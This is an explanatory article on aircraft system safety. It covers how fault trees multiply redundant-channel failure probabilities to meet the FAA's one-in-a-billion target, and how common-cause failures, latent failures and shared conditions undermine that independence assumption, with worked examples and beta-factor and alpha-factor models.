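# Independence assumptions and common-mode failures in aircraft fault trees

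## Fault trees and the one-in-a-billion target

The systems that keep an airliner flying are redundant, which means the aircraft has two or more ways of performing the same function, called channels, and can keep flying if it loses one. Before a regulator such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will certify a new type of aircraft, the maker has to show that no catastrophic system failure is expected in the whole life of the fleet. By convention, that means a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Makers can't test this directly, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Instead, they calculate the probability, largely by multiplying the much larger failure probabilities of the separate channels, and organise the calculation with a diagram called a fault tree.

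Multiplying the channels' failure probabilities is valid only if the channels are independent, meaning that one channel's failure doesn't change the probability of another's. Real channels share an airframe, a mechanic, a design team, and often a power supply. If one cause can affect every channel at once, the true probability of losing them all can be far higher than the calculated one.

### How a fault tree works

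A fault tree works down from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that would cause it. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) traces the method to the American aerospace and missile programmes of the 1960s. Analysts of the Minuteman missile drew only three trees, one for each event they most wanted to avoid, such as the motor igniting accidentally. Early in the Apollo project, the calculated chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back was unacceptably low, and NASA largely gave up quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

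An aeroplane might have two hydraulic systems, left and right, that move its control surfaces. The unwanted event, or top event, is the loss of all hydraulic power, and it goes at the top of the fault tree. An AND gate below it shows that the top event happens only if all the events under the gate happen, which here means that both the left and right systems fail. Each system's failure has an OR gate below it, where any one of the events under the gate is enough. A system fails if its pump breaks, its fluid leaks away, or its pump loses electricity. These are the basic events, which the analyst breaks down no further.

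The next step is to find the minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a smallest set of basic failures that is enough to cause the top event. Write P for a broken pump, L for a leak and E for a lost electrical supply, with a plus sign for OR and a product for AND. If each pump has its own supply, the tree reads

(P1 + L1 + E1)(P2 + L2 + E2)

which multiplies out to nine pairs, such as a broken left pump together with a leak on the right. No single event brings down both systems. Now let one supply feed both pumps, so that the same event E appears in each bracket. The expression simplifies to

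E + (P1 + L1)(P2 + L2)

and there are five minimal cut sets: four pairs, and E by itself. The aeroplane still has two pumps and two sets of pipes, but one electrical failure now takes away all its hydraulic power.

The tree showed the shared supply only because the analyst knew about it and drew the same event in both branches. If both systems instead contained seals from one bad batch, the tree would still show L1 and L2 as separate events, and nothing in the algebra would connect them. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to be suspicious of any minimal cut set consisting of failures of identical parts, because a single manufacturing defect or environmental sensitivity could make all the parts fail together and "negate a redundancy". They also stress that a tree includes only the faults its analyst considers realistic, so it omits any shared cause that nobody thought of.

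To estimate the probability of the top event, analysts usually add the probabilities of its minimal cut sets. Regulators want the result as an average probability per flight hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on complying with the US system safety rule, defines this as the number of times the event is expected to occur during the entire operating life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours those aircraft are expected to fly. In practice, analysts normally calculate the probability of the event during a flight of average length and divide it by the length in hours. For example, a probability of five in a billion on a five-hour flight is an average of one in a billion per flight hour.

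That division would make a failure that matters only during landing look ten times safer on a ten-hour flight than on a one-hour flight, though the aircraft lands once on each. For events tied to one phase of flight, the FAA therefore applies the limit to each flight, whatever its length.

### Failures, errors and shared causes

The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence that prevents a component from functioning as intended, whether the component stops working or does the wrong thing. An error is either a wrong or omitted action by a pilot or mechanic, or a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. The second kind, called a development error, is present in every copy of the item. Errors can cause failures, but the FAA does not count them as failures.

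Fault-tree arithmetic can include pump wear because the pump's maker can estimate its rate from service records. A wrong line in a specification has no comparable rate, since it is present from the first flight and has an effect only when particular conditions expose it. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to assign probabilities to errors by crews or mechanics. For mistakes in complex designs, it relies on development assurance, a disciplined process of checking requirements and verifying that the design meets them.

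In a fault tree, "fault" is a broader term than "failure". Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a drawbridge that starts to open because its attendant gave the command at the wrong moment. The bridge responded correctly to the command, so it has not failed, but an analyst studying accidents on the bridge would have to include the event.

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more channels through one shared cause, whether or not they fail in the same way. For example, a fire in an equipment bay could disable two hydraulic systems in different ways, stopping the left pump by burning through its wiring and draining the right system by melting a fluid line. A common-mode failure is a common-cause failure in which the channels fail in the same way, as when the same defective seal gives out on both sides.

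In a cascade, one channel's failure makes the next channel's failure much more likely. If the left pump breaks, for example, the right pump takes on the whole load, which can destroy it. The two failures are not independent, even though no outside event damaged both pumps.

The FAA uses "common cause" and "common mode" without formally defining either, and it tells applicants to consider cascading effects when they look for common causes. Its list of possible sources includes leaking fluids, small fires, excessive voltage, a burst pressure vessel, a sensor that supplies data to several systems, and a mistake in manufacture or maintenance.

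### Severity classes

The worse an event would be, the less probable it has to be. Engineers analyze failure conditions, which are states of the aircraft that result from failures or errors, and classify them by the severity of their effects. The FAA uses five classes.

| Class | Typical effects | Probability term | Average probability per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
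| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | 10^-3 or less, but above 10^-5 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possible injuries | Remote | 10^-5 or less, but above 10^-7 |
| Hazardous | Greatly reduced margins, serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10^-7 or less, but above 10^-9 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10^-9 or less |

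A failure condition also complies if its calculated probability is below the range for its class. The FAA does not ask for a calculation for minor conditions. "Multiple fatalities" means two or more.

The numbers are guidance. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments*, a final rule published in August 2024, added the legal definitions to the regulations in words. An extremely improbable failure condition is one that is not anticipated to occur during the total operational life of all aircraft of a type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 50,000 hours accumulates 50 million hours. A condition with a probability of exactly 10^-9 per hour would occur 0.05 times on average in that time, so the number and the verbal definition agree fairly well for a fleet of that size.

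The FAA also applies the 10^-9 limit flexibly. Data on component failure rates are seldom precise, so a calculated 3 × 10^-9 can still pass as "on the order of" 10^-9. Conversely, a result below 10^-9 is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur, and the agency regards a calculation alone as generally insufficient to show that a condition is extremely improbable.

### Where 10^-9 came from

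The figure goes back to Concorde, according to the history appended to the FAA's circular. When the British aviation authority worked on the aircraft's certification standard in the 1960s, it took the probability of a severe accident to be about 10^-6 per flight hour. It roughly estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, so the probability of a severe accident from that source should be below 10^-7 per hour.

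At this stage there was no number for an individual catastrophic failure condition. The British regulators held that no single failure should foreseeably cause a catastrophe, whatever its probability, and they limited only the total for all catastrophic conditions together. But showing that the total stayed below 10^-7 meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft and adding up the results, which turned out to be onerous and somewhat impractical. So they took a shortcut, and it passed into the British Civil Airworthiness Requirements. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems, and gave each an equal share:

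10^-6 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10^-9

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982, in the first version of its circular, and has kept the same values since. It defends them on the grounds that aircraft have achieved a level of safety in service, under these values combined with fail-safe design and qualitative checks, that it still considers acceptable. It does not present the values as targets for the accident rate.

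That is a reasonable defence of the system as a whole, but it does little to justify the number on its own. One in a billion is a share of a risk budget, and its size depends on two rough estimates and a guess at how many ways an aircraft can fail catastrophically. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each at the limit, would have three times the risk originally budgeted, even though every one of its fault trees passed. "Not anticipated" applies to each condition separately, so even with 100 conditions at the limit, the fleet of 1,000 aircraft above could meet that standard and still suffer about five catastrophic system failures over its life.

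The British regulators applied the figure to what they called "statistically controllable" conditions. They never meant it to excuse a single failure that could destroy the aircraft, which a separate rule prohibited.

### The two legal demands and the meaning of a single failure

Current US law keeps that separation. Section 25.1309(b)(1) of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, part of the airworthiness standards for transport aircraft, requires that each catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and, separately, that it not result from a single failure.

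The single-failure requirement applies an older principle called fail-safe design. The designer assumes that any one component, however reliable, can fail on any flight, and makes sure that the aircraft would survive. A valve with a failure probability of one in a trillion per hour would easily meet the probability requirement, but the design would still be illegal if losing that valve alone could bring the aircraft down.

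The FAA allows a narrow exception for failures that any knowledgeable, experienced person would agree will not occur, but applicants may not use probabilities to justify it. This part of the rule does not apply to a few hazards, such as bursting engine rotors and jammed flight controls, because other sections cover them.

The FAA acknowledges that it inadvertently removed the general prohibition from the regulation in 1970. Manufacturers followed the principle anyway, and the 2024 rule made it explicit again.

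The FAA's circular defines a single failure as any failure, or any set of failures that "cannot be shown to be independent from each other". If the same contaminated fluid stops two pumps, that counts as a single failure.

The aircraft maker Bombardier objected to the draft definition of "single failure". It found the wording ambiguous, since most single failures affect only one part, and proposed limiting the term to a single occurrence that affects one component, part or element. The FAA refused because it wants applicants to treat a common-mode failure of several components as a single failure, and the narrower wording would have excluded such failures. Canada's regulator asked how the definition applies to events such as bird strikes, which are not failures of anything on the aircraft. The FAA answered that safety assessments generally assume such an event happens, without giving it a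 probability, and then examine its effects on the systems.

If the maker cannot show that leaks in the left and right hydraulic systems are independent, the calculated probability of both leaking has no basis, because it came from multiplying the two leak probabilities. A better estimate of how often both leak together might fix that, and might even come out below 10^-9, but the design could still fail to comply. Under the FAA's definition, the two leaks count as a single failure unless the maker shows that they are independent, and if losing all hydraulic power is catastrophic, the regulation prohibits the design at any probability. The maker therefore needs to show independence to comply with the regulation as well as to justify the calculation.

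The ban on single failures is in the regulation, but the definition is in the advisory circular, which is not binding by itself, and an applicant may propose another way of showing compliance. Applicants can still learn from the definition how the agency that grants the certificate interprets its own rule.

The FAA asks for specific studies to ensure that independence "can either be assured or deemed acceptable". It does not insist on perfect independence, which two machines in the same airframe could hardly have. One of these studies is common-mode analysis, a qualitative check that events combined under an AND gate are as independent as the fault tree assumes.

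## How multiplying redundant channels reaches the target

To quantify a fault tree, an analyst multiplies the failure probabilities at each AND gate. On paper, components that each fail about once every 100,000 hours can therefore provide a function that the aircraft loses less than once in a billion hours.

### The product rule

Suppose an aircraft loses some function only if two channels, A and B, fail on the same flight. Over a very large number of flights, the fraction on which both fail equals the fraction on which A fails, multiplied by the fraction of those flights on which B fails as well:

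P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

This is true of any two events, whatever the connection between them. The last term is a conditional probability: the probability that B fails on a flight on which A fails. If A's failure leaves B's probability unchanged, P(B given A) is the same as P(B), and the equation reduces to

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

Fault trees normally use this second form. It is convenient because a manufacturer can estimate P(A) and P(B) from separate records for each component, without data on the two failing together.

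Suppose each of two channels fails once in 100,000 one-hour flights. In its 2022 proposal for the current safety rule, the FAA described about that reliability as typical of components in systems that rely on redundancy to prevent a catastrophe. If the channels are independent, the probability that both fail is 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10 per flight, a tenth of the target.

If the maker does not assume independence, the target sets a limit on P(B given A), the probability that B fails once A has failed. Since P(A) is 10^-5, P(B given A) can be at most 10^-4, or one case in 10,000, to keep the joint probability at or below 10^-9. If B failed in one case in 100, the joint probability would be 10^-7, a hundred times the limit. If B always failed along with A, the joint probability would be 10^-5, the same as the probability of A failing alone, so the second channel would not reduce the risk.

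Makers can hardly measure a conditional probability that small. Channel A fails about 10,000 times in a billion flight hours, so it would take roughly that much flying to see whether B fails along with it more than once. A fleet that flies 50 million hours in its lifetime would have about 500 failures of A. Even if B worked each time A failed, nobody could tell from that record whether the conditional probability was one in 10,000 or one in 1,000.

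Adding a third channel, C, multiplies the probability of losing the function by the probability that C fails given that A and B both have. If three independent channels each fail on one flight in 1,000, the probability that all three fail on the same flight is 10^-9. But if whatever disables A and B also disables C half the time, adding C only halves the probability of losing the function.

### From failure rates to probabilities

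A component with a constant failure rate λ has a probability of 1 − exp(−λt) of failing within time t. When λt is small, this is almost exactly λt, so analysts multiply the failure rate by the exposure time. A pump with a failure rate of 10^-5 per hour has a probability of about 2.5 × 10^-5 of failing during a 2.5-hour flight.

The FAA tells applicants to use a component's failure rate from its mature period, after early manufacturing defects have shown up and before it starts to wear out. The rate should cover every cause of failure, including the environment. Each channel's rate therefore includes failures from causes it shares with its partner, but the multiplication treats those failures as independent. Models such as the beta factor separate them out. Beta is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a shared cause.

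Exposure time is the time between successive confirmations that an item works. If the crew would notice a failure at once and mechanics would fix it before the next departure, the exposure time is one flight. A latent failure goes undetected when it happens. For example, a backup valve that stays shut in normal flight could be jammed for months, and the crew would find out only when they needed it, so its exposure time runs from one inspection to the next. With a failure rate of 10^-6 per hour, the probability that the valve is jammed by the end of an inspection interval is about 10^-5 for a 10-hour interval and 10^-2 for a 10,000-hour one.

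This makes the maintenance schedule part of the calculation. A maker can improve the result a thousandfold without changing the valve by having mechanics check it a thousand times as often.

### A worked example

The FAA's advisory circular includes a small fault tree, with ten basic events, for a catastrophic failure condition on an aircraft whose flights last 2.5 hours. Codes beginning with A label active failures, which are evident when they happen, and codes beginning with L label latent failures.

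| Event | Failure rate per hour | Exposure time (hours) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A001 | 1 × 10^-7 | 2.5 | 2.5 × 10^-7 |
| A002 | 2 × 10^-5 | 2.5 | 5 × 10^-5 |
| A003 | 6.5 × 10^-7 | 2.5 | 1.625 × 10^-6 |
| A004 | 1 × 10^-5 | 2.5 | 2.5 × 10^-5 |
| A005 | 1 × 10^-6 | 2.5 | 2.5 × 10^-6 |
| L001 | 4 × 10^-6 | 1,000 | 4 × 10^-3 |
| L002 | 5 × 10^-6 | 100 | 5 × 10^-4 |
| L003 | 1 × 10^-6 | 10 | 1 × 10^-5 |
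| L004 | 1 × 10^-7 | 10 | 1 × 10^-6 |
| L005 | 1 × 10^-6 | 10 | 1 × 10^-5 |

The published version misprints the failure rate of L005, and in one of two places that of L003, as 10^6 per hour. The probabilities printed beside these rates show that the exponent should be −6.

There are seven minimal cut sets. The probability of each is the product of the probabilities of its events.

| Cut set | Events | Multiplication | Probability per flight |
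|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A001, L001 | 2.5 × 10^-7 × 4 × 10^-3 | 1.0 × 10^-9 |
| 2 | A002, L003 | 5 × 10^-5 × 1 × 10^-5 | 5.0 × 10^-10 |
| 3 | A004, L003 | 2.5 × 10^-5 × 1 × 10^-5 | 2.5 × 10^-10 |
| 4 | A004, L005 | 2.5 × 10^-5 × 1 × 10^-5 | 2.5 × 10^-10 |
| 5 | A002, A005 | 5 × 10^-5 × 2.5 × 10^-6 | 1.25 × 10^-10 |
| 6 | A003, L004 | 1.625 × 10^-6 × 1 × 10^-6 | 1.6 × 10^-12 |
| 7 | A002, L001, L002 | 5 × 10^-5 × 4 × 10^-3 × 5 × 10^-4 | 1.0 × 10^-10 |

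The seven probabilities add up to about 2.2 × 10^-9 per flight. Dividing by 2.5 hours gives 8.9 × 10^-10 per flight hour, just inside the target.

The figures for the latent failures are somewhat pessimistic. L001 reaches a probability of 4 × 10^-3 only at the end of its 1,000-hour interval, and its average over the interval's 400 flights is about half that.

Adding the cut sets' probabilities is also safe. A flight on which two cut sets occurred together would count twice, so the sum can overstate the probability of the top event but never understate it, whether or not the failures are independent. But if a latent failure and its active partner tend to occur together, multiplying their probabilities gives a result that is too low, possibly by a very large factor.

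Cut set 6 shows how much the total can depend on the independence assumption. It contributes less than a thousandth of the total, so an analyst looking for weak points would probably ignore it. Now suppose that the ten failure rates stay the same, but whatever causes L004 also damages the other component, so that A003 occurs on 1 in 100 of the flights on which L004 is present. The probability of the pair becomes 10^-6 × 10^-2 = 10^-8 per flight, about 6,000 times the value in the table. The total rises to 4.9 × 10^-9 per hour, nearly five times the target, and cut set 6 contributes four-fifths of it.

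### Latent failures and the limits on pairs

Even if every failure were independent, a design with these numbers would not comply with the current regulation. Three of the seven cut sets violate limits in section 25.1309(b)(5), which the FAA added in 2024 for catastrophic conditions that result from two failures, either of which could stay latent for more than one flight.

The limits exist because the average risk can meet the target even when a few flights are very dangerous. If a latent failure is present on one flight in a million, and the second failure needed for a catastrophe has a rate of 10^-3 per hour, the average catastrophe rate is 10^-9 per hour, which meets the target. But an aircraft that takes off with the latent failure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe in each hour of that flight, and its crew doesn't know about the failure. The FAA uses the term "specific risk"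 for the risk on a given flight due to a condition present on that flight, and distinguishes it from the average risk over all flights.

Its main example was the loss of a Lauda Air Boeing 767 in 1991. The aircraft took off with a control valve that nobody knew was contaminated in a thrust reverser, the device that redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. This left the aircraft a single failure away from catastrophe. Investigators found that a short circuit then combined with the contaminated valve to deploy the reverser in flight. The FAA attributes 223 deaths to the accident.

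The agency also reviewed service reports and found cases where one of the two failures in such a pair had already occurred. Operators had reported several latent failures of a brake in the high-lift system, which extends surfaces on the wing to increase lift at low speed. If the system's driveshaft had also broken, the pilots could have lost control.

Under the FAA's rule, the manufacturer must first show that it is impractical to make the system tolerate more faults, for example by adding another channel or a monitor that would reveal the latent failure. The design must then meet two numerical limits. After any single latent failure, the total probability of a catastrophe from the active failures that could follow must be remote (on the order of 10^-5 per hour or less). For each active failure, the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with it must add up to no more than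 1/1000.

Cut set 1 breaks the second limit. The probability of L001 is 4/1000 because mechanics check for it only every 1,000 hours. Checking every 250 hours would lower the probability to 1/1000, which meets the limit.

Cut sets 2 and 3 break the first limit. Both include L003, and once L003 has happened, either A002 or A004 completes a catastrophic pair. The rates of A002 and A004 add up to 3 × 10^-5 per hour. The FAA is willing to treat a result up to twice the nominal limit as "on the order of" 10^-5, but this total is three times the limit. (The circular labels the probabilities per 2.5-hour flight as hourly and compares them with the hourly limit, but the conclusion is the same either way.) More frequent inspections would not help, since this limit assumes that L003 has already happened. The maker would need a more reliable component in place of A002, or a monitor that reveals L003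 before the next flight. With the monitor, the pairs would fall outside the rule.

Cut sets 4 and 6 satisfy both limits, and cut set 5 contains no latent failure. The limits do not apply to cut set 7 because it needs three failures, although two of them are latent and could leave the aircraft one failure from disaster. It is still covered by the more general section 25.1309(b)(4), which requires manufacturers to eliminate latent failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition as far as practical, and otherwise to minimise how long they last. The FAA waives this requirement if the design would meet its probability limits even if the latent failure were certain to be present, with its probability set to 1 in the product.

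The limits on pairs apply in addition to the overall target. A pair at both limits would have a probability of 10^-5 × 10^-3 = 10^-8 per hour, ten times the target. The FAA notes that if the latent failure has a probability of 10^-3, the other failure must have a rate of about 10^-6 per hour, and if the other failure has a rate of 10^-5 per hour, the latent failure must have a probability of about 10^-4.

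Both numbers were based on the performance of existing aircraft. The advisory group that recommended them chose 10^-5 because typical components had demonstrated that reliability, and it feared that a stricter limit would force manufacturers to redesign systems with an acceptable service record. It chose 1/1000 after finding that the probability of a latent failure between inspections very rarely exceeded that. The group wanted to soften this limit to "on the order of" 1/1000, but the FAA and its Canadian counterpart dissented because the phrase would have defeated the purpose of a clear criterion.

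The first limit in effect caps a conditional probability, which the simple product leaves out. However, the FAA's example calculates this probability by assuming that the latent failure has happened and then adding up the ordinary rates of the active failures. If the latent failure makes an active one more likely, or if one cause tends to produce both, the result is too low in the same way as the product. The two limits do reduce how large the error can be, because two failures can't occur together more often than the rarer one occurs.

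### Channels that share conditions

The probability that two channels fail together can be far higher than the product of their individual failure probabilities, even if neither channel affects the other and no single event breaks both. Exposure to the same conditions is enough, because heat, vibration, dust and poor maintenance can raise the failure probability of every channel on the aircraft at the same time.

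Let p be the probability that a channel fails on a particular flight. Both channels have the same p, which varies from flight to flight with the conditions. On any one flight the channels fail independently, so the probability that both fail is p². Over the fleet, the probability that both fail is the mean of p².

The analyst doesn't see p for each flight. Service records give only the mean of p, which we can call m, and the product rule then gives m². The variance of p is the mean of (p − m)². Expanding the square gives

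variance of p = mean of p² − 2m × m + m² = mean of p² − m²

and therefore

P(both fail) = m² + variance of p

A variance is never negative, so in this situation the product cannot be too high. It is exact only if p is the same on every flight.

Suppose conditions are harsh on one flight in 1,000, and each channel fails with a probability of 0.01 on those flights and never on others. Each channel's mean failure probability is 0.001 × 0.01 = 10^-5, as in the first example, and multiplying the two means again gives 10^-10. The true probability that both channels fail is 0.001 × 0.01² = 10^-7. If the flights last an hour, a design that appeared to beat the target by a factor of ten misses it by a factor of a hundred.

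In a billion flights, a million have harsh conditions. Channel A fails on 10,000 of those, and B also fails on 100 of the 10,000. A's failure does not affect B, but A fails only on harsh flights, where B's probability of failure is 0.01. P(B given A) is therefore 0.01, a thousand times B's average over all flights.

A third identical channel would also help much less than expected. All three would fail with a probability of 0.001 × 0.01³ = 10^-9, which makes a total loss only 100 times rarer than with two channels. Under the product rule, it would be 100,000 times rarer.

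Mild variation in p raises the joint probability only slightly. If p were 0.5 × 10^-5 on half of all flights and 1.5 × 10^-5 on the rest, the joint probability would be 25% above the product. With a mean of 10^-5 and one-hour flights, the joint probability passes 10^-9 only if the standard deviation of p exceeds three times the mean. The dangerous conditions are therefore rare ones that make failure much more likely, and these are hard to notice in an average failure rate.

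If the channels respond differently to conditions, the covariance of their failure probabilities replaces the variance in the formula. The covariance measures how far the two probabilities rise and fall together. It could be negative if one channel is sensitive to heat and the other to cold, and the probability that both fail would then be lower than the product of their average failure probabilities. The same mathematics applies to redundant software, with program inputs in place of flight conditions.

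Flight length is the simplest shared condition, because every channel has longer to fail on a long flight. Suppose two channels each fail at 10^-5 per hour, on a fleet that flies equal numbers of one-hour and nine-hour flights. A calculation for the average five-hour flight gives 5 × 10^-10 per hour for the loss of both, but the true figure is 8.2 × 10^-10. The FAA's average-flight method ignores this variation in flight length, but the agency tells applicants to use a better model where the difference is likely to be significant. It gives the example of a fluid leak that becomes critical only on flights longer than average.

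Age is another condition that channels often share. Two identical pumps installed on the same day and run under the same load will wear out at about the same time. A constant failure rate cannot represent this. The FAA asks manufacturers to consider the ageing of similar redundant components when they schedule maintenance, and to set replacement times where necessary.

For weather and other outside conditions, the agency usually has applicants assume a probability of 1 that the aircraft will meet the conditions it was designed for, such as ordinary icing. Applicants then calculate how the channels behave in ice and take no credit for flights that avoid it. This removes the problem but makes the result somewhat pessimistic.

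For rarer events, the FAA publishes probabilities that applicants can use directly in the multiplication, such as 4 × 10^-8 per flight for a fire in a cargo compartment. If the extinguishing system were unavailable on one flight in 1,000, multiplying the two probabilities would give 4 × 10^-11 per flight. That figure would be far too low if the fire started in wiring that the extinguishers needed. The FAA warns applicants to make sure the event and the failure are independent, or to account for the connection.

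An analyst who knows about a harsh condition can add it to the fault tree as a separate event. In the example above, the cut set would then consist of the condition, A's failure in it and B's failure in it, giving the correct probability of 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10^-7. This requires knowing which condition matters and how often each channel fails in it, neither of which can be found from a failure rate averaged over all flights.

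## The beta factor and other models of shared failure

Many shared causes are discovered only after they have disabled equipment, so analysts can't include them in a fault tree in advance. In the 1970s, nuclear engineers adopted a rough way to account for these causes: they estimated how often redundant equipment fails together and added an event with that probability to the tree.

In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published WASH-1400, a large study of reactor risk. The study accounted for redundant equipment failing together, but had little basis for the probabilities it used. In the NASA paper *Common Cause Failure Modeling*, Stott, Britton and colleagues consider whether nuclear methods suit spacecraft. They quote a critic who called the validity of the WASH-1400 procedure "extremely weak". They also date the beta-factor model, by the engineer Karl Fleming, to 1975.

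### Splitting a channel's failures in two

Suppose a channel fails on a given flight with probability q. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of those failures that come from a cause shared with the partner channel, and the model assumes that such a cause always disables both. Each channel then has an independent failure probability of (1 − β)q, and the pair has a shared failure probability of βq. The function is lost if the shared event happens or if two independent failures coincide:

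P(both fail) = ((1 − β)q)² + βq

The shared event appears under both channels in the fault tree, like the electrical supply for both hydraulic pumps in the earlier example, and forms a minimal cut set by itself.

The shared event should cover only causes that the tree does not already show. If the analyst has modeled failure of the electrical supply as a separate event, β must exclude it, or the calculation counts it twice.

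For two channels that each fail on one flight in 100,000, the model gives these probabilities per flight:

| β | Two independent failures | Shared failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.1 × 10^-11 | 10^-6 | 1.0 × 10^-6 |
| 0.01 | 9.8 × 10^-11 | 10^-7 | 1.0 × 10^-7 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 × 10^-10 | 10^-8 | 1.0 × 10^-8 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0 × 10^-10 | 10^-9 | 1.1 × 10^-9 |

For one-hour flights, the design meets the 10^-9 target only when β is about 0.0001 or less. This matches the previous section's limit on P(B given A), because β nearly equals that probability when shared failures dominate.

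Better components help less than the product rule suggests. Halving q quarters the product but only halves the shared term, and if the maker improves only the independent part, the shared term doesn't change at all. Suppose q = 10^-5 and β = 0.01, and the maker then makes independent failures ten times rarer. Each channel's total failure probability drops to about 1.1 × 10^-6, but the shared probability is still 10^-7, so β rises to about 0.09. An analyst who kept β at 0.01 would get a joint probability about nine times too low.

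A third identical channel barely reduces the risk of total failure in this model, because the shared cause disables it too. The probability of losing all three channels is ((1 − β)q)³ + βq, which is 0.1% lower than the two-channel figure when β = 0.01.

In the FAA's example tree, even a small fraction of shared failures could push the failure condition above its target of 10^-9 per hour. Cut set 5 pairs two active failures, A002 and A005, with rates of 2 × 10^-5 and 10^-6 per hour, and it accounted for about 6% of the calculated total. If 1% of A005 failures came from a cause that also produces A002, the pair would occur at an extra rate of 0.01 × 10^-6 = 10^-8 per hour, which is ten times the target for the whole failure condition. The limits on latent failures would not catch this problem because both failures are active.

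### Three or more channels

A cause that disables two channels doesn't always disable a third, so the beta-factor model tends to be too pessimistic for larger groups. The multiple Greek letter model adds a parameter for each extra channel. For three channels, β is the fraction of a channel's failures that at least one other channel shares, and γ (gamma) is the fraction of those that all three share. One cause then disables all three with probability βγq. With q = 10^-5, β = 0.01 and γ = 0.3, this probability is 3 × 10^-8, compared with 10^-7 in the beta-factor model, which in effect sets γ to 1.

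The alpha-factor model counts failure events instead of failed components. Its parameter α_k is the share of events in which exactly k components fail, so analysts can estimate it directly from a log of events. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), an Idaho National Laboratory report for the NRC, gives average values for groups of three components in US reactors: α1 = 0.981, α2 = 0.0144 and α3 = 0.00468.

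In 1,000 failure events, then, one component fails in 981, two fail in 14.4 and all three fail in 4.68. The number of component failures is

981 + 2 × 14.4 + 3 × 4.68 = 1,024

or about 341 for each channel. Every triple event includes any given channel, so triple events make up 4.68/341, or 1.4%, of its failures. There are three possible pairs, each with 4.8 events, and 4.8/341 is also 1.4%.

If each channel fails with a probability of 10^-5, the probability that one cause disables all three is 1.4 × 10^-7. The product rule would give 10^-15. If the function needs two working channels, it is lost when any two fail. Adding the probabilities of the three pair failures and the triple failure from shared causes gives about 5.6 × 10^-7, to which coinciding independent failures add only 3 × 10^-10.

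The general formula for the probability that one cause disables a particular set of k channels out of m, and no others, is

Q_k = (k / C(m − 1, k − 1)) × (α_k / α_t) × q

Here C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose a channel's k − 1 partners from the other m − 1, and α_t = α1 + 2α2 + … + mα_m is the average number of components that fail per event.

A shock model describes how shared failures arise. In the usual version, the binomial failure rate model, shocks hit the whole system at random at a rate μ, and each channel fails with probability p at each shock, independently of the others. Single shocks therefore disable all m channels at a rate of μp^m. The harsh flights in the previous section fit this model, with a shock on one flight in 1,000 and p = 0.01. Each extra channel multiplies the rate of total loss from shocks by p, which reduces it 100-fold if p is 0.01 and not at all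 if p is 1.

However many channels there are, the model has only three parameters, μ, p and the rate of independent failures. But a shock that breaks nothing leaves no record, so nobody can count shocks directly. Kelly and Hemphill tested several estimation methods on simulated data as sparse as real plant records. The binomial failure rate methods did best when common-cause failures were extremely improbable, but they could underestimate the risk when the failures did not fit the model's pattern.

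Failure rates recorded for emergency diesel generators at nuclear plants fall between those predicted by the beta-factor model and the product rule. *Update of the Common Cause Failure Reliability Data Book* (Håkansson and Johanson, 2022) reports that shared causes stop both generators in a group of two from starting at a rate of 1.32 × 10^-6 per hour, and all four in a group of four at 1.33 × 10^-7 per hour. Total loss was thus about ten times rarer in groups of four than in groups of two. In the groups of four, events that disabled exactly three generators (1.2 × 10^-7 per hour) were about as frequent as events that disabled all four, so a cause that had reached three generators had about an even chance of reaching the fourth.

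### Event databases

The NRC's database is the main American source for these parameters. An event counts as a common-cause failure if a single cause makes at least two components in the same system fail or degrade, close enough together in time to threaten the system's task. The database excludes failures caused by other equipment, such as a common power supply, because analysts are expected to draw those in the fault tree.

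For groups of two, Ma and Kvarfordt give an average α2 of 0.0205 for 1997–2015, about half the 0.0407 for 1991–2005. α2 is the fraction of all failure events in which both channels fail. It is smaller than the corresponding beta factor, which is the fraction of one channel's failures that also affect the other. In 1,000 events with 20.5 double failures, each channel fails about 510 times, so β is 20.5/510, or about 0.04. The older figure corresponds to a β of about 0.08.

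Components differ widely, which the averages don't show. The value below for motor-driven pumps in all systems comes from *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and the rest come from Ma and Kvarfordt. The β values were calculated with the same conversion as above.

| Component and failure | α2 | Approximate β |
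|---|---|---|
| Screens at cooling-water intakes, clogged in extreme conditions | 0.153 | 0.27 |
| Air-operated valves in the auxiliary feedwater system, failing to open | 0.048 | 0.09 |
| Motor-driven pumps in the auxiliary feedwater system, failing to start | 0.0365 | 0.07 |
| Motor-driven pumps in all systems, failing to start | 0.0107 | 0.02 |
| Turbine-driven pumps in two boiling-water reactor cooling systems, failing to start | 0.0054 | 0.01 |

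Intake screens have the highest value, which makes sense because they all stand in the same water, and a storm that fills it with debris reaches them all.

The turbine-driven pumps had 64 independent failures between 2006 and 2020 and no shared ones. Their α2 is still above zero because the laboratory combines each component's record with a starting estimate, or prior, drawn from all components. The prior is equivalent to 0.47 shared failures in 22.9 events. Adding the 64 independent failures gives an α2 of 0.47/(22.9 + 64) = 0.0054.

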